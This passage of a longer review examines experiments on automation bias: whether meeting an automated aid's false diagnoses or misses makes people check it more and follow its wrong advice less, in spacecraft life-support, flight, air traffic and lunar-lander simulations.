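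The first false diagnosis came after practice had ended, when the students believed that the real work had begun. The experiment therefore tests early experience with an aid, which is not quite the same as training. In the group's first experiment, trainees encountered false diagnoses while they were still learning to use AFIRA. This difference could matter in either direction. People may take a failure at work more seriously than one in an exercise, where they half expect something to go wrong. But no responsible employer would make a real plant's aid mislead a new operator, so copying the experiment would require a simulator, and the operator would know that the plant wasn't real.

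Neither paper says how many of the 44 students who met the early failure followed the wrong advice, so it is unclear whether people learned more from falling for it or from catching it. The papers also don't say whether the early and final false diagnoses concerned the same fault. If they did, some students may only have learned to recognise that mistake.

### Two feedback loops

Manzey and colleagues expected two feedback loops to govern how much people check. One is the self-reinforcing process described earlier, in which good advice gradually reduces checking. In the other, the aid gives wrong advice, the user's trust falls, and the user goes back to checking. They assumed that the second loop is much stronger, so that one failure can undo the effect of many successes. They based this assumption largely on earlier studies of trust, such as one by Lee and Moray (1992).

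If both loops work as described, trust should climb slowly over a run of correct diagnoses and drop sharply at a failure. Checking should decline over the run, though from a higher level among students who had experienced an early failure. Students should also follow the final false diagnosis more often after 20 correct diagnoses than after five, because they have had longer to grow careless. The results support the predictions about trust quite well, but give much less support to the idea that repeated success reduces checking.

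### Trust fell fast and came back slowly

The students rated their trust in AFIRA on a ten-point scale. The researchers hid this question among 17 others about the trustworthiness and reliability of AFIRA and the spacecraft's subsystems, so the students would not guess the purpose of the study. The researchers analysed the ratings only for the two long schedules.

Students who had met no early failure started with fairly high trust, and their ratings rose over the first three blocks, during two hours of good advice. The single false diagnosis at the end then lowered their trust to slightly below where it had started.

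Students who experienced the early failure rated their trust in AFIRA much lower at the end of the first block than before it, even though AFIRA had diagnosed five faults correctly in the meantime. Their trust recovered over the next ten correct diagnoses but never reached that of the other students. The second failure lowered it again, but by less than the first.

Reichenbach and colleagues conclude that it took about 20 good experiences to make up for the single early failure. That number is less exact than it sounds, because nobody rated AFIRA after 20 correct diagnoses without a further mistake. Students gave ratings before each block and at the end of the session, so their last rating before the second failure came after 15 correct diagnoses, and their next came after the second failure. The number also depends on what counts as making up for a failure. The authors write that these students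 regained their initial level of trust, but the students still trusted AFIRA less than those who met no early failure, whose trust had risen in the meantime.

### Checking stayed higher for two hours

During the 20 correct diagnoses on the long schedules, students who had experienced the early failure opened 97.4 per cent of the readings they needed, compared with 92.0 per cent for the other students. The difference is statistically significant, and the reported test implies a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly one to ten percentage points.

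The gap is small in practice. If a typical diagnosis takes three checks, 20 diagnoses take 60. The average student would skip about five of those checks without an early failure, and one or two with it.

The early failure raised checking, and the gap between the two groups did not change significantly over the four blocks. This is the best evidence in the experiment that the effect of one failure can outlast a run of good advice. But checking did not decline significantly among the students who had no early failure either, so the experiment cannot show that a failure protects people against growing careless.

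Trust rose with success, as the first feedback loop predicts, but checking did not change. Although Manzey and colleagues write that both loops determined how much the students checked, their checking data show only the effect of failure.

The stable checking could still be consistent with the loop for two reasons. First, the students may have cut back on readings that were useful but not strictly necessary, as students did in the 2012 paper's first experiment. The papers report only the necessary readings for the second experiment, so a drop in the others would not show. Second, two hours may be too short. Manzey and colleagues note that such effects usually develop over months or years at work, while a laboratory study has to produce them in an afternoon. Neither point is evidence that checking would have declined, but both make its stability less reassuring.

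The two groups took about equally long to confirm or reject a diagnosis. This makes sense because the more careful students opened only about one extra reading for every six faults, which took a few seconds in AutoCAMS. Where a check means phoning a colleague or walking to the other end of a plant, the same increase in thoroughness would take noticeable time, and people might not keep it up through two hours of correct advice.

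Manzey and colleagues conclude that a failure has a more lasting effect on behaviour than on trust. The two did differ, since trust was recovering while checking held steady, but trust was still lower than the other students' at the last rating before the second failure. Perhaps the early failure got students into a routine of opening every reading, which they then kept up without needing to be suspicious. That would be convenient, because lasting distrust could also make people reject good advice.

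### Fewer errors, mainly on the short schedules

The final false diagnosis showed whether any of this helped. The p-values in the table come from Fisher's exact test.

| Correct diagnoses before the final failure | Errors without an early failure | Errors with an early failure | Two-sided p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 of 22 (27.3%) | 0 of 22 (0%) | 0.02 |
| 20 | 3 of 22 (13.6%) | 2 of 22 (9.1%) | 1.00 |
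| Both schedules together | 9 of 44 (20.4%) | 2 of 44 (4.5%) | 0.049 |

Both papers emphasise the bottom row, in which the early failure cut commission errors by more than three quarters. This is the Berlin group's first direct evidence that meeting a false diagnosis reduces these errors as well as increasing checking, but it is fragile. The authors used a chi-squared test, which gives a p-value of about 0.02, but its approximation can make the p-value too low when so few people make the error. Fisher's test gives a p-value just under the usual threshold of 0.05. If one more student with an early failure had followed the false diagnosis, the p-value would have been about 0.12.

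Students without an early failure made seven more errors than students with one, and six of those seven were on the short schedules, which had only five correct diagnoses. The evidence that an early failure protected students is fairly good on those schedules, but the protection had to last only half an hour.

After 20 correct diagnoses, the difference is one student. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 25 percentage points fewer errors with an early failure to about 16 points more. Both no protection and lasting protection as strong as the pooled figures suggest fall well within that range. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a drop from 20 per cent to 5 per cent, researchers would need 70 to 80 people on each schedule, over three times as many as they had.

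The experiment is too small to show whether the protection lasted or wore off. Only two students with an early failure made the error, and both were on the long schedule. If the early failure protected people equally well on both schedules, both errors would still fall on the long one by chance about one time in six.

Students who had met no early failure should have been more careless after 20 correct diagnoses than after five, but only three of them followed the false diagnosis after the long run, compared with six after the short one. The difference could easily be chance (p = 0.46), and Manzey and colleagues acknowledge that the result was somewhat contrary to expectations. With only three errors after the long run, there was also little room for an early failure to reduce them.

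That rate of three in 22 looks unusually low. In the first experiment, 18 of 42 students followed a false diagnosis after 18 correct ones, a run of nearly the same length. The students in the second experiment had passed a practical test on a separate day, whereas those in the first had answered a questionnaire about the procedures, so they may have been better at the task. An early failure might make a bigger difference over a long run of correct diagnoses among people more inclined to accept wrong advice.

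The evidence on checking and the evidence on errors also come mostly from different students. The papers report checking scores only for the long schedules, where the students with an early failure checked more but made only one error fewer. The clear drop in errors came on the short schedules. The experiment therefore doesn't establish that the early failure prevented errors by making students check more, because no group shows both more checking and a clear drop in errors.

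Research on prescribing gives the second step some outside support. Lyell, Coiera and Magrabi found that people verified the safety of prescriptions less when they had computerised decision support. When that support was wrong, less verification was associated with more prescribing errors. This association is still a correlation, and conscientiousness could explain both the verification and the errors.

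### How 11 students came to accept the wrong diagnosis

The log, together with the questions that students answered when the simulation stopped, allowed the researchers to sort the 11 errors by cause.

Six of the students had not opened all the readings they needed. This is complacency in the ordinary sense, and a verification score detects it.

Four had opened everything but could not correctly report what they had seen. Three of them are the students mentioned earlier who remembered the nitrogen flow as normal when it had been far too low. The fourth could not recall how two important readings compared, although the log showed that he had looked at both.

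The last student had opened all the readings and could report that they contradicted AFIRA, but he accepted its diagnosis anyway and could not give a clear reason. Psychologists call this discounting. It accounted for one of the 11 errors, though it is probably what most people imagine when they hear that someone trusted a machine over the evidence.

In the first experiment, an even larger share of the errors, 11 of 18, followed a complete check. But nobody questioned those 11 students afterwards, so the experiment cannot show how many failed to take in the readings and how many noticed the contradiction and dismissed it.

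In the second experiment, four of the five students who checked everything and accepted the false diagnosis could not recall all the necessary readings they had checked, compared with only four of the 77 who rejected it. This difference is some evidence of looking without seeing, but part of it is inevitable. A student who rejects a diagnosis because the nitrogen flow is too low will naturally remember that reading. The false memories may also have formed after the decision, since someone who has just accepted a diagnosis may fill in a forgotten reading with whatever value would fit it.

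In the first experiment, only the students who caught the false diagnosis slowed down over the readings. Someone who noticed a contradiction and then dismissed it would probably have slowed down too. Manzey and colleagues also think the students are unlikely to have misunderstood the readings, because they were well trained and the readings contradicted AFIRA unequivocally. Inattention is therefore the best explanation for most of these errors, though the direct evidence for it comes from four people.

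### Whether it matters how much the aid does

The second experiment used only the most automated version of AFIRA, so its results might not apply to aids that leave more to the operator. The first experiment compared all three versions, with 14 students using each. The false diagnosis misled six of the students whose aid only gave a diagnosis, seven of those whose aid also listed the actions to take, and five of those whose aid carried out the repair. There is no sign that more automation made students more likely to accept a wrong diagnosis, though the groups were too small to rule out a moderate difference.

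It did affect how they checked the hardest faults, which call for trial interventions as well as readings. Students with the most automated aid usually opened the readings but tended to skip the interventions. They never had to operate the controls after a correct diagnosis, and Manzey and colleagues suggest that they carried the habit of not using them over into checking.

These students also had more trouble when the aid was gone. While they had it, they kept the oxygen level in range during faults better than the others did. In a final block without the aid, they controlled the oxygen slightly worse than they had at the start of the day, whereas students who had used the two less automated versions did much better than at the start. Learning to distrust a diagnosis is of limited use to an operator who has lost practice at keeping the spacecraft stable by hand. Early failures may also help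 a little with manual control, since each one forces the operator to take over for a while, but the second experiment did not measure this.

### Which errors an early failure could repair

An early failure is most likely to correct incomplete checking. Students who have seen AFIRA give a wrong diagnosis know that skipping a reading can matter, and students who had seen this skipped fewer readings.

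A failure should also reduce discounting, because it lowers trust in the aid. Someone who sees a low nitrogen flow when AFIRA's diagnosis requires a normal one has to decide which to believe, and a recent failure makes the aid less believable. But there was only one case of discounting among the 88 students, so there was little to reduce.

It is harder to judge whether an early failure reduces looking without seeing. These students were already opening every reading, so an early failure could help them only by making them more attentive. In the first experiment, students who later caught the false diagnosis had spent no more time per reading on correct diagnoses than students who later missed it, and the two groups differed in attention only when the diagnosis was wrong. The time students spent on correct diagnoses therefore can't show whether an early failure made them more attentive.

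Neither paper breaks down the 11 errors by schedule, and the totals fit opposite conclusions. If both of the students who erred after an early failure had opened every reading, then the early failure reduced errors from incomplete checking from six to none, but errors after a complete check only from three to two. That would suggest an early failure makes people more thorough without making them more attentive. If both had instead skipped a reading, then errors from incomplete checking fell from four to two, and errors after a complete check fell from five to none. In that case, improved attention would account for most of the benefit.

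Researchers outside the Berlin group have been less hopeful than Reichenbach and colleagues, who suggest that experiencing failures directly may be an effective countermeasure. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* lists exposure to automation failures among the remedies that have had little success so far, and adds that the problem is made worse when people look at information without taking it in. "Little success" seems too harsh a description of an experiment in which errors fell from nine to two, but the concern about attention is fair.

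*Eye-Tracking Evidence That Verifiable Explanations Support Visual Evidence Checking* reports a similar difficulty with a different remedy: giving some readers of AI-assisted chest X-rays explanations that they could check against the image. When the AI was wrong, these readers looked back and forth between its output and the X-ray more often, and they were less inclined to adopt its advice without checking. There was weaker evidence that they more often checked the advice and then rejected it.

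Trainers could try to train attention directly, for instance by having trainees say what each reading shows before they confirm a diagnosis. The questionnaire in the second experiment asked students for much the same thing, but only after they had decided.

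## Testing trainees a week after practice

In the Berlin study of misses, trainees went straight from practice to the test, with the aid's failures fresh in their minds. An operator at work may go much longer before the first real failure. Sauer, Chavaillaz and Wastell (2016) tested trainees a week after practice.

Forty-five people trained for three and a half hours on a simulated process-control task with an automated aid for repairing faults. For one group, the aid detected every fault and diagnosed it correctly. For another, it detected the faults but was prone to false diagnoses, and for the rest it was prone to misses. A week later, everyone came back for a three-hour test in which the aid both missed faults and misdiagnosed them.

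The Berlin group had studied practice with false diagnoses and practice with misses in separate experiments, so it could not compare them directly. A direct comparison removes one of the usual doubts about failure exposure, that people check more simply because they have learned that the aid can fail. Both groups that experienced failures had learned this, so if they react differently to a false diagnosis, the likely reason is the kind of failure they experienced.

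The trainees seem to have reacted differently to the aid's failures. When the aid gave a false diagnosis, people who had practised with misses showed very high automation bias. The bias also led to far more errors when the aid gave a false diagnosis than when it missed a fault. Practice had left the groups with different levels of trust in the aid, but these differences disappeared during the test.

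Sauer and colleagues conclude only that experiencing failures in training "has some consequences". Reichenbach and colleagues were much more hopeful about the effects of early failures.

### Did practice with false diagnoses protect anyone?

The article's abstract gives no error rates for the three groups. It singles out the people who practised with misses, which suggests that the other two groups did better, but it does not rank those two. Without that ranking, readers cannot tell whether false diagnoses in practice protected people, misses in practice harmed them, or both.

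Suppose that each group had 15 people and that each person received one false diagnosis in the test. Suppose also that 13 of the people who had practised with misses followed it, compared with six of those who had practised with false diagnoses. This difference would be significant on Fisher's exact test (p = 0.02), but its interpretation would depend on how many people followed the false diagnosis in the group that had practised with the faultless aid.

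| Errors after faultless practice (invented) | p against practice with false diagnoses (6 of 15) | p against practice with misses (13 of 15) | Most natural reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 of 15 | 0.06 | 1.00 | False diagnoses protected people, and misses made no difference |
| 10 of 15 | 0.27 | 0.39 | Perhaps a little of each |
| 6 of 15 | 1.00 | 0.02 | Misses did harm, and false diagnoses made no difference |

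In the top row, practice with false diagnoses halves the errors compared with faultless practice, but the difference falls just short of statistical significance. Researchers with those results could truthfully report that bias was very high after practice with misses and not mention protection. Several false diagnoses per person, or a continuous measure such as a verification score, would give an experiment of this size more power, but probably not enough to detect a moderate difference reliably.

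Earlier evidence suggests that harm from practice with misses is the less likely explanation. In an imperfect comparison, Bahner and colleagues found no sign that such practice made people more likely to follow a false diagnosis. There is also independent evidence that practice with false diagnoses makes people check diagnoses more. Together, the experiments suggest that practice with misses doesn't prepare people for a false diagnosis. It is still unclear whether it leaves them worse off than practice with faultless automation.

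### Why people may still believe an aid that misses faults

One possible explanation is that an aid can miss faults and still be right every time it gives a diagnosis, as AFIRA was when the Berlin trainees practised with misses. Such practice gives people no more reason to doubt a diagnosis than practice with an aid that never fails.

This is a hypothesis, not a finding of the experiment, though research on simpler aids offers some support. Students in the gauge-watching experiment by Dixon and colleagues responded to a miss-prone aid's alerts as quickly as to a perfect one's. Bartlett and McCarley (2018), in *No tendency for human operators to agree with automation whose response bias matches their own*, cite evidence that people can be more reluctant to use an aid prone to false alarms than one prone to misses, even when the two kinds of error look alike on the screen. People apparently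 lose less trust in an aid that misses things. The support is indirect because this research concerns false alarms, not false diagnoses.

The hypothesis explains why practice with misses might not help, but not why it would do harm, since a shorter run of correct diagnoses is no more convincing than a longer one. Harm would need another cause. Trainees who have had to hunt for unannounced faults might be so relieved to get a diagnosis that they accept it. Or they might put their effort into watching the plant during quiet periods and have less left for checking what the aid reports.

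Researchers could test the basic idea cheaply by asking trainees, after practice, to rate separately how well the aid notices faults and how well it names their causes. If the hypothesis is right, trainees who saw the aid miss faults during practice should give a lower first rating than trainees whose aid was faultless, but about the same second rating. A higher second rating would be a reason to worry about harm. A single overall trust score cannot distinguish these outcomes.

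### The differences in trust disappeared

It is not very surprising that the groups' trust converged. During the test, everyone spent three hours with an aid that failed in the same two ways, and this experience was more recent than their practice. People who began the test with high trust could also lose more of it. In the Berlin experiments, a single false diagnosis lowered trust sharply.

Another process-control experiment had a similar result. Forty people trained for three hours with a system that was either fully reliable or only 50 per cent reliable, then worked for two and a half hours with one that was either fully reliable or 60 per cent reliable. Training had no strong effect on their performance or complacency. People were complacent when the system they used after training was fully reliable. They could choose how much of the work to automate, which gave them a way of adapting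 that AFIRA's users lacked, but the result still casts some doubt on the idea that a bad experience in training will outweigh good experience later.

But people who trust an aid equally may still differ in how much they check it. Slides on trust in automation from the US National Academies describe the correlation between trusting an aid and depending on it as positive but often low, and warn against using one as a proxy for the other. The convergence in trust therefore does not show that practice had stopped affecting behaviour.

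### Wrong advice and missing advice

In theory, a miss seems the harder failure to handle. Three failures that researchers have staged in process-control simulations create quite different amounts of work for the operator.

| Failure | Alarm | Diagnosis | What the operator has to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| False diagnosis | On | Wrong | Reject the diagnosis and find the real cause |
| Missing advice | On | None | Find the cause |
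| Miss | Off | None | Notice the fault and find the cause |

Yet Sauer and colleagues found far more errors after false diagnoses than after misses, and older experiments had similar results. Overall, students with an aid in both Skitka's flight simulation and the Berlin study of misses followed its wrong advice more often than they overlooked an event it had missed.

The two error rates measure slightly different things. An operator commits to a false diagnosis when sending the repair order, but an operator who misses a fault still has some time to notice that a value is drifting. That time depends on the fault and on the time limit the experimenters choose. A slow leak with a generous limit will produce few omission errors, but a sudden failure with a tight limit would produce more and could reverse the ranking of the two rates.

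The order of the failures can also distort the comparison. Someone who has just noticed one mistake by the aid may watch more closely for the next, and so be more likely to catch the second failure. Wickens and colleagues note that earlier comparisons of incorrect and missing advice had this problem. They avoided it by giving each kind of failure to a separate group after several trials with perfect advice. A control group worked without an aid throughout.

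When the advice was correct, it made diagnosis faster and more accurate and reduced workload. Both kinds of failure reduced this benefit. When the advice was missing, people were slower and somewhat less accurate, which Wickens and colleagues attribute to complacency. When the advice was wrong, accuracy fell much further. Neither group had met a failure before, so different expectations cannot explain the gap. However, the experiment compares wrong advice with missing advice rather than with a miss, so it does not by itself confirm what Sauer and colleagues found.

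Clegg, Wickens and colleagues report a closely related experiment in *Circadian Effects on Simple Components of Complex Task Performance*. They tested 49 students on AutoCAMS at either five in the morning or five in the afternoon, mainly to see whether the time of day affects performance. The students had learned the task two or three days earlier with an aid that made no mistakes, but they had been told that it could fail and that they should verify its diagnoses. An alarm signaled every fault.

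| AFIRA's advice | Diagnostic accuracy | Time the affected gas was out of range |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.89 | 85 seconds |
| Wrong | 0.17 | 177 seconds |
| Missing | 0.66 | 130 seconds |

Diagnostic accuracy is the share of a student's repair orders that were correct. A student who follows the false diagnosis, sees the repair fail and then finds the right cause gets one order out of two right and scores 0.5. The average was 0.17, so no more than 17 per cent of the students could have had a perfect score, and at least four in five sent one or more wrong orders.

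This happened after only a few correct diagnoses, so people can accept a wrong one without first seeing a long run of success. The students had only 30 to 40 minutes of slides and a five-minute practice block, much less training than those in Berlin, and some may have been unable to tell that AFIRA was wrong. But with no advice they averaged 0.66, so many of them could diagnose a fault themselves.

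The last two rows are harder to compare than the equivalent results in the experiment by Wickens and colleagues, because every student got the wrong advice first and the missing advice afterwards. By the last block they had just seen AFIRA fail, and they took more diagnostic steps before sending a repair order. The first failure may have taught them to be careful, or they may have taken more steps because they had no advice to rely on. The times in the last column also need adjusting, because students had five minutes left in the block after the wrong advice and four after the missing advice. Wrong advice did far more harm to the diagnosis than to the cabin air, where the gas was out of range for about 59 per cent of the remaining time after wrong advice and 54 per cent after missing advice.

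In the same experiment, students had just received a false diagnosis, but before the last fault they looked at the oxygen and nitrogen readings no more often than they had earlier. If anything, they looked less as the session went on. The last block allowed only a minute to measure this, but the result matches the Berlin finding that false diagnoses do not make people more watchful in quiet periods.

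The students who came in at five in the morning took more diagnostic steps when AFIRA's advice was wrong than when it was right, while the afternoon students took the same number in both cases. Clegg and colleagues think the morning students kept themselves busy to make up for being tired. Yet the two groups' diagnostic accuracy did not differ significantly. With only about 25 people in each group, a modest benefit could have gone undetected, but the extra checking clearly did not keep most of the morning students from a wrong diagnosis.

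### Why wrong advice is harder to catch

When advice is missing, the operator can see that the aid has failed. A false diagnosis appears in the same place and format as a correct one, so the operator can detect it only by checking the raw readings. *Development, Testing, and Validation of a Model-Based Tool to Predict Operator Responses* describes a computer model that Sebok, Wickens and Sargent built for NASA to predict how astronauts will cope when automation fails. The model accounts for this difference by adding a penalty when nothing signals the failure, such as when a display keeps showing bad data after its sensor breaks instead of going blank. Sebok and colleagues based the penalty partly on a finding by Wickens and colleagues, which they summarise as a bias towards following incorrect but plausible guidance.

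The plausibility of AFIRA's false diagnoses probably matters too. They name faults that can occur, which gives the operator a reason to stop searching. An operator with no diagnosis has to keep looking until the readings make sense. This may also be why a miss is sometimes easier to recover from than a false diagnosis, despite the extra work. Once the operator notices the drifting value, there is no false diagnosis on the screen to mislead them.

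Wickens and colleagues compare their result with research on simple alarms, where false alarms cause more trouble than misses. The ranking is similar, but repeated false alarms lead people to ignore the alarm even when it is right, whereas a false diagnosis leads them to follow the aid's recommendation when they should not. A trainer who wants to prevent commission errors therefore cannot simply replace false diagnoses with false alarms during practice, because false alarms may teach people to respond slowly to real faults without teaching them to question the cause the aid gives.

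Wickens and colleagues recommend that the aid show lower confidence in uncertain conditions, which would give the operator a visible reason to check. This would not help when the aid displays a false diagnosis with high confidence, as might happen when a broken sensor sends it a normal-looking value. The operator would then still have to open the other readings without prompting.

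## Earlier failures in flight, air traffic control and driving simulators

Nearly all the evidence so far comes from simulated process control, and much of it from one fictional spacecraft. If experiencing a failure makes people check an aid more, the effect should also appear when they fly aircraft, watch radar screens or ride in cars that steer themselves. Researchers have staged failures in all these kinds of simulators, but mostly to answer other questions. None of the flight or air traffic control experiments below compares people who had already experienced an aid's failure with people who had only been warned, so they provide indirect evidence about the effect of failure exposure.

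The experiments also measure different skills. An operator first has to notice that something is wrong, then diagnose it, then handle it. Complacency is mainly a problem of noticing. A pilot who has practised engine failures many times may be able to shut down the correct engine within ten seconds of learning that it has failed, but this skill gives her no reason to look at the engine gauges while the warning system is silent. Better handling is therefore not evidence of less complacency. Diagnosis is harder to classify, because an operator who receives a false diagnosis from an automated aid has to notice that the aid is wrong before looking for the real cause.

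### Noticing a failure late in a session

Molloy and Parasuraman (1996), in *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure*, studied how well people notice an automation failure that happens only once. One group tracked a target, managed fuel and monitored the engines in a flight simulation. A second group only monitored the engines, and a third did a simple visual monitoring task. Each session lasted 30 minutes.

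People doing all three flight tasks were worse at noticing the automation's single failure than engine malfunctions under manual control. More of them caught the failure if it came in the first ten minutes than if it came in the last ten. People who only monitored the engines did equally well at both times.

The simple watching task showed the same decline, so part of the problem is probably that watching anything for half an hour is hard, with or without automation. An early failure can correct a person's belief that an aid needs no checking, but it may do less for someone who is tired or bored. The experiment shows a decline that earlier failures would have to counteract, but it didn't test whether they can, because no participant had experienced one.

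Exposure to failures does not always seem to help. In a 1993 experiment by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, busy people became most complacent when the automation's reliability was constant, even though it still sometimes failed. After about 20 minutes, they were much worse at detecting failures than people whose automation varied in reliability. They may have overlooked many of the earlier failures, which would have left them little to learn from.

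A study of air traffic control comes closer to testing an early failure followed by a long run of correct alerts. In *A Comparison of Detection Efficiency on an Air Traffic Control Monitoring Task* (Thackray and Touchstone, 1989), 40 students watched 16 aircraft on a simulated radar screen for two hours. Occasionally, two aircraft on the same flight path were at the same altitude, and the students had to spot them and decide whether they might collide. Half of the students had an aid that announced these pairs. The experimenters warned these students that the aid would probably miss a few.

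The aid missed two pairs on course to collide, one about 15 minutes into the session and the other in the last 10 to 15 minutes. In between, it gave roughly 17 correct alerts. The other 20 students had to find every pair without an aid.

| Conflict that the aid missed | Average detection time with the aid | Average detection time without it | Overlooked with the aid | Overlooked without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
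| Early | 28.2 seconds | 14.1 seconds | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Late | 26.0 seconds | 23.9 seconds | 5 of 20 | 4 of 20 |

At the early miss, students with the aid took twice as long to notice the conflict as those without one, a statistically significant difference. By the late miss, the gap had almost disappeared, mainly because the students without an aid became slower. The aided students' average time barely changed, so the smaller gap does not show that the first miss taught them to keep looking. The first miss does seem to have had that effect in the Berlin study of misses.

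The early miss might still have helped. Students without an aid slowed down by about ten seconds over the session, and those with one might have slowed down just as much if the early miss had not made them more watchful. Or the students with an aid may already have been about as slow as students get on this task. Thackray and Touchstone would have needed a third group, whose aid missed only the late conflict, to find out.

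The average times late in the session also leave out the conflicts that people overlooked. Each conflict stayed on the screen for 90 seconds, and counting each overlooked one as 90 seconds would have made the times vary far more than the researchers report. The counts in the last two columns are therefore a better guide to the end of the session.

All 20 aided students caught the early conflict, so they had all seen that the aid could miss something, but a quarter still overlooked the late one. Noticing one failure therefore does not guarantee noticing the next. However, nearly as many students without an aid overlooked the same conflict, and they had no aid to be complacent about. Both groups reported being much more bored and tired at the end than at the start. If experiencing an early miss halved the 25 per cent rate of overlooked conflicts, researchers would need about 150 people in each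 group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the improvement.

Another measure suggests that the aided students kept watching the screen. From time to time three Xs replaced an aircraft's altitude, which the aid did not announce. Both groups caught all of these, equally fast, and were no slower at the end. Spotting an X takes only a glance, whereas finding two equal altitudes means comparing numbers across the screen. The aid may have made students less willing to do that comparison without changing how they scanned. A trainer who judged them by where they were looking would have missed the difference.

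### Missing a truck, then a plane

Kennedy, Stephens and colleagues, in *Repeated Induction of Inattentional Blindness in a Simulated Aviation Environment*, tested whether people who overlook one unexpected event notice the next. Inattentional blindness is the failure to notice something plainly visible because attention is elsewhere. Sixty non-pilots flew the last five minutes of a landing twice. Automation controlled flight path and speed for 20 of them and only speed for another 20, while the remaining 20 flew entirely by hand.

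About ten seconds before touchdown on the first landing, a truck drove onto the runway. The screens then went blank, and a questionnaire asked whether the participants had seen anything on or above the runway. On the second landing, a small plane crossed above the runway. The experiment measured only whether participants noticed the truck and the plane, since each landing ended before they could do much in response.

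Overall, 42 of the 60 missed the truck and 30 missed the plane. The counts below follow from the percentages and group changes in the paper.

| Who flew | Missed the truck | Missed the plane | Missed the truck but caught the plane | Caught the truck but missed the plane |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automation | 17 of 20 | 9 of 20 | 8 | 0 |
| Automation and participant | 10 of 20 | 7 of 20 | 5 | 2 |
| Participant | 15 of 20 | 14 of 20 | 2 | 1 |

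The improvement among people with full automation is hard to attribute to chance. Eight of them did better the second time and none did worse, a result with a probability of about 0.008 if improvement and decline were equally likely. They also rated the second landing as more mentally demanding, while the other two groups' overall workload ratings fell. Kennedy and colleagues conclude that these participants, who had more attention to spare than people busy flying the plane, used it once they knew that it mattered.

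The comparison between the groups is less certain. Of those who had missed the truck, 8 of 17 with full automation caught the plane, compared with 2 of 15 who flew by hand. The difference is just short of significance on Fisher's exact test (p = 0.06), but it suggests that exposure to a failure may help least when people have many other things to do, which is also when complacency is most likely.

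This is a weak test of failure exposure because the automation did not fail. It kept the plane on its path, and it was not designed to detect trucks. The participants had to report any deviations from that path, and there were none. For the 42 people who missed the truck, the only sign of it was a question afterwards that suggested there had been something to see. The questionnaire was therefore closer to a warning than to an experience of failure, though it was more specific than "the aid may fail".

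The study also had no group that flew the second landing without first encountering the truck and the question. Some of the improvement could come from ordinary practice at landing, or from a plane in the air being easier to see than a truck on the ground. Kennedy and colleagues expected the questions to influence the second landing, but half of the participants still missed the plane.

### Frequent failures and earlier failures

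People may also notice more failures simply because failures are common at the time. Marquez and Ramirez, in *Level of Automation and Failure Frequency Effects on Simulated Lunar Lander Performance*, had ten pilots each land a simulated spacecraft on the Moon 32 times. Failures occurred on 24 landings (75 per cent) for five of the pilots and on 8 (25 per cent) for the other five. Each pilot made half the landings by hand and half on autopilot.

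The researchers kept the automation 100 per cent reliable and made the spacecraft fail instead. Either a thruster stuck on, which tilted the craft, or the radar became noisy, which made the altitude and speed readings jitter. A pilot scored a hit by detecting the failure and correctly identifying which of the two it was, so the experiment measured noticing and diagnosing together, but not complacency towards an aid.

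Pilots who experienced frequent failures detected about 92.5 per cent of them. For pilots who experienced rare failures, the paper's text gives 87.5 per cent, but the two rates in its table, 83 per cent on autopilot and 78 per cent by hand, average about 81. The frequent-failure group also reported failures on slightly fewer normal landings, 14 per cent compared with 19 per cent for the rare-failure group.

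Marquez and Ramirez combined these rates into a standard measure of sensitivity, d′ ("d prime"), which shows how well a person tells failures from normal operation:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a rate into a position on the normal curve, measured in standard deviations. The researchers calculated d′ for each pilot, but the group averages, with the table's figure for the rare-failure group, give a rough idea of the difference:

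Frequent failures: z(0.925) − z(0.14) = 1.44 + 1.08 = 2.52

Rare failures: z(0.81) − z(0.19) = 0.88 + 0.88 = 1.76

The difference in sensitivity was barely significant (p = 0.048), with only five pilots in each group. The groups did not differ significantly in their criterion, a separate measure of how much evidence a person needs before reporting a failure. If pilots in the frequent-failure group had merely come to expect failures, they should have reported them more readily, with more hits and more false alarms. They had more hits but slightly fewer false alarms, which seems to reflect skill at recognising the two failures more than an expectation that failures would occur.

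The difference between the groups arose during the test, because both had trained in the same way, with failures on half the landings in the part of training that included them. But halfway through the test, one group had met about 12 failures and the other about four, so the difference could reflect the current failure rate, the practice pilots had gained during the test, or both. Switching the groups' failure rates at that point would have helped separate these explanations. If only the current rate matters, pilots who moved from frequent to rare failures should soon have done no better than those who had met rare failures from the start.

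Testing trainees at a high failure rate may overstate how well they would catch failures on the job. An operator who catches nine failures in ten when something breaks on most flights could catch a much smaller share in a job where almost nothing breaks. Marquez and Ramirez recommend assessing pilots at low failure rates as well as high ones.

### Practising the diagnosis of autopilot failures

Van Leeuwen, Landman and colleagues at Delft University of Technology studied how best to practise failures (*Using problem-based exploratory training to improve pilot understanding of autopilot functions*, 2024). They trained 45 general aviation pilots for two hours in a moving flight simulator. The training included five failures that affected the autopilot or the instruments, and each pilot flew every failure twice.

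In one of them, a blocked tube corrupted the airspeed reading. The autopilot mode that climbs at a chosen airspeed stopped working properly, but modes that did not use airspeed still worked. The pilot had to work out which reading was wrong and switch to the most advanced mode that did not depend on it.

The three groups of 15 differed only in how they first encountered each failure. Instructors told the control group in advance what would fail and how to respond. The other two groups had to work this out for themselves, though one of them received two hints, such as being asked whether they had looked at the other screen. Everyone knew the solution before the second attempt.

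The test consisted of six flights with one failure each, four of them new and two from the training. Pilots who had explored with hints diagnosed 74 per cent of the problems correctly, compared with 51 per cent for those who had explored without hints and 49 per cent for the control group. The hinted group did significantly better than each of the other groups. The pilots did about equally well on new and familiar failures.

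All three groups had practised with the same failures, so the experiment cannot show whether practising with failures is better than practising without them. It does show that pilots learned more about diagnosis from unannounced failures when they were given hints. Pilots who were surprised by the failures but got no hints diagnosed no more of them than pilots who had known what was coming. The feedback in the Berlin study of misses may have helped its trainees in a similar way.

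Pilots had little chance to become complacent in the Delft test because it took place on the same day as the training and every flight contained a failure. On two of the six flights, the instruments also announced the failure and the autopilot switched modes by itself. The pilots' main task was to diagnose the problem and handle it by choosing a mode. Both exploring groups took about two minutes on average to select the best working mode, compared with two and a half minutes for the control group. After correction for multiple comparisons, only the group without hints was significantly faster than the control group.

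*The Effectiveness of Simulating Active Problem Solving in Pilot Training* (Van Leeuwen, 2020), which reports an earlier version of the experiment, compared ten pilots who had to solve the training failures themselves with ten who knew about them in advance. The groups did not differ significantly on any overall measure of how well they dealt with failures. The first group had solved only 42 per cent of the training failures on their first attempt, which may have been too few for them to learn much.

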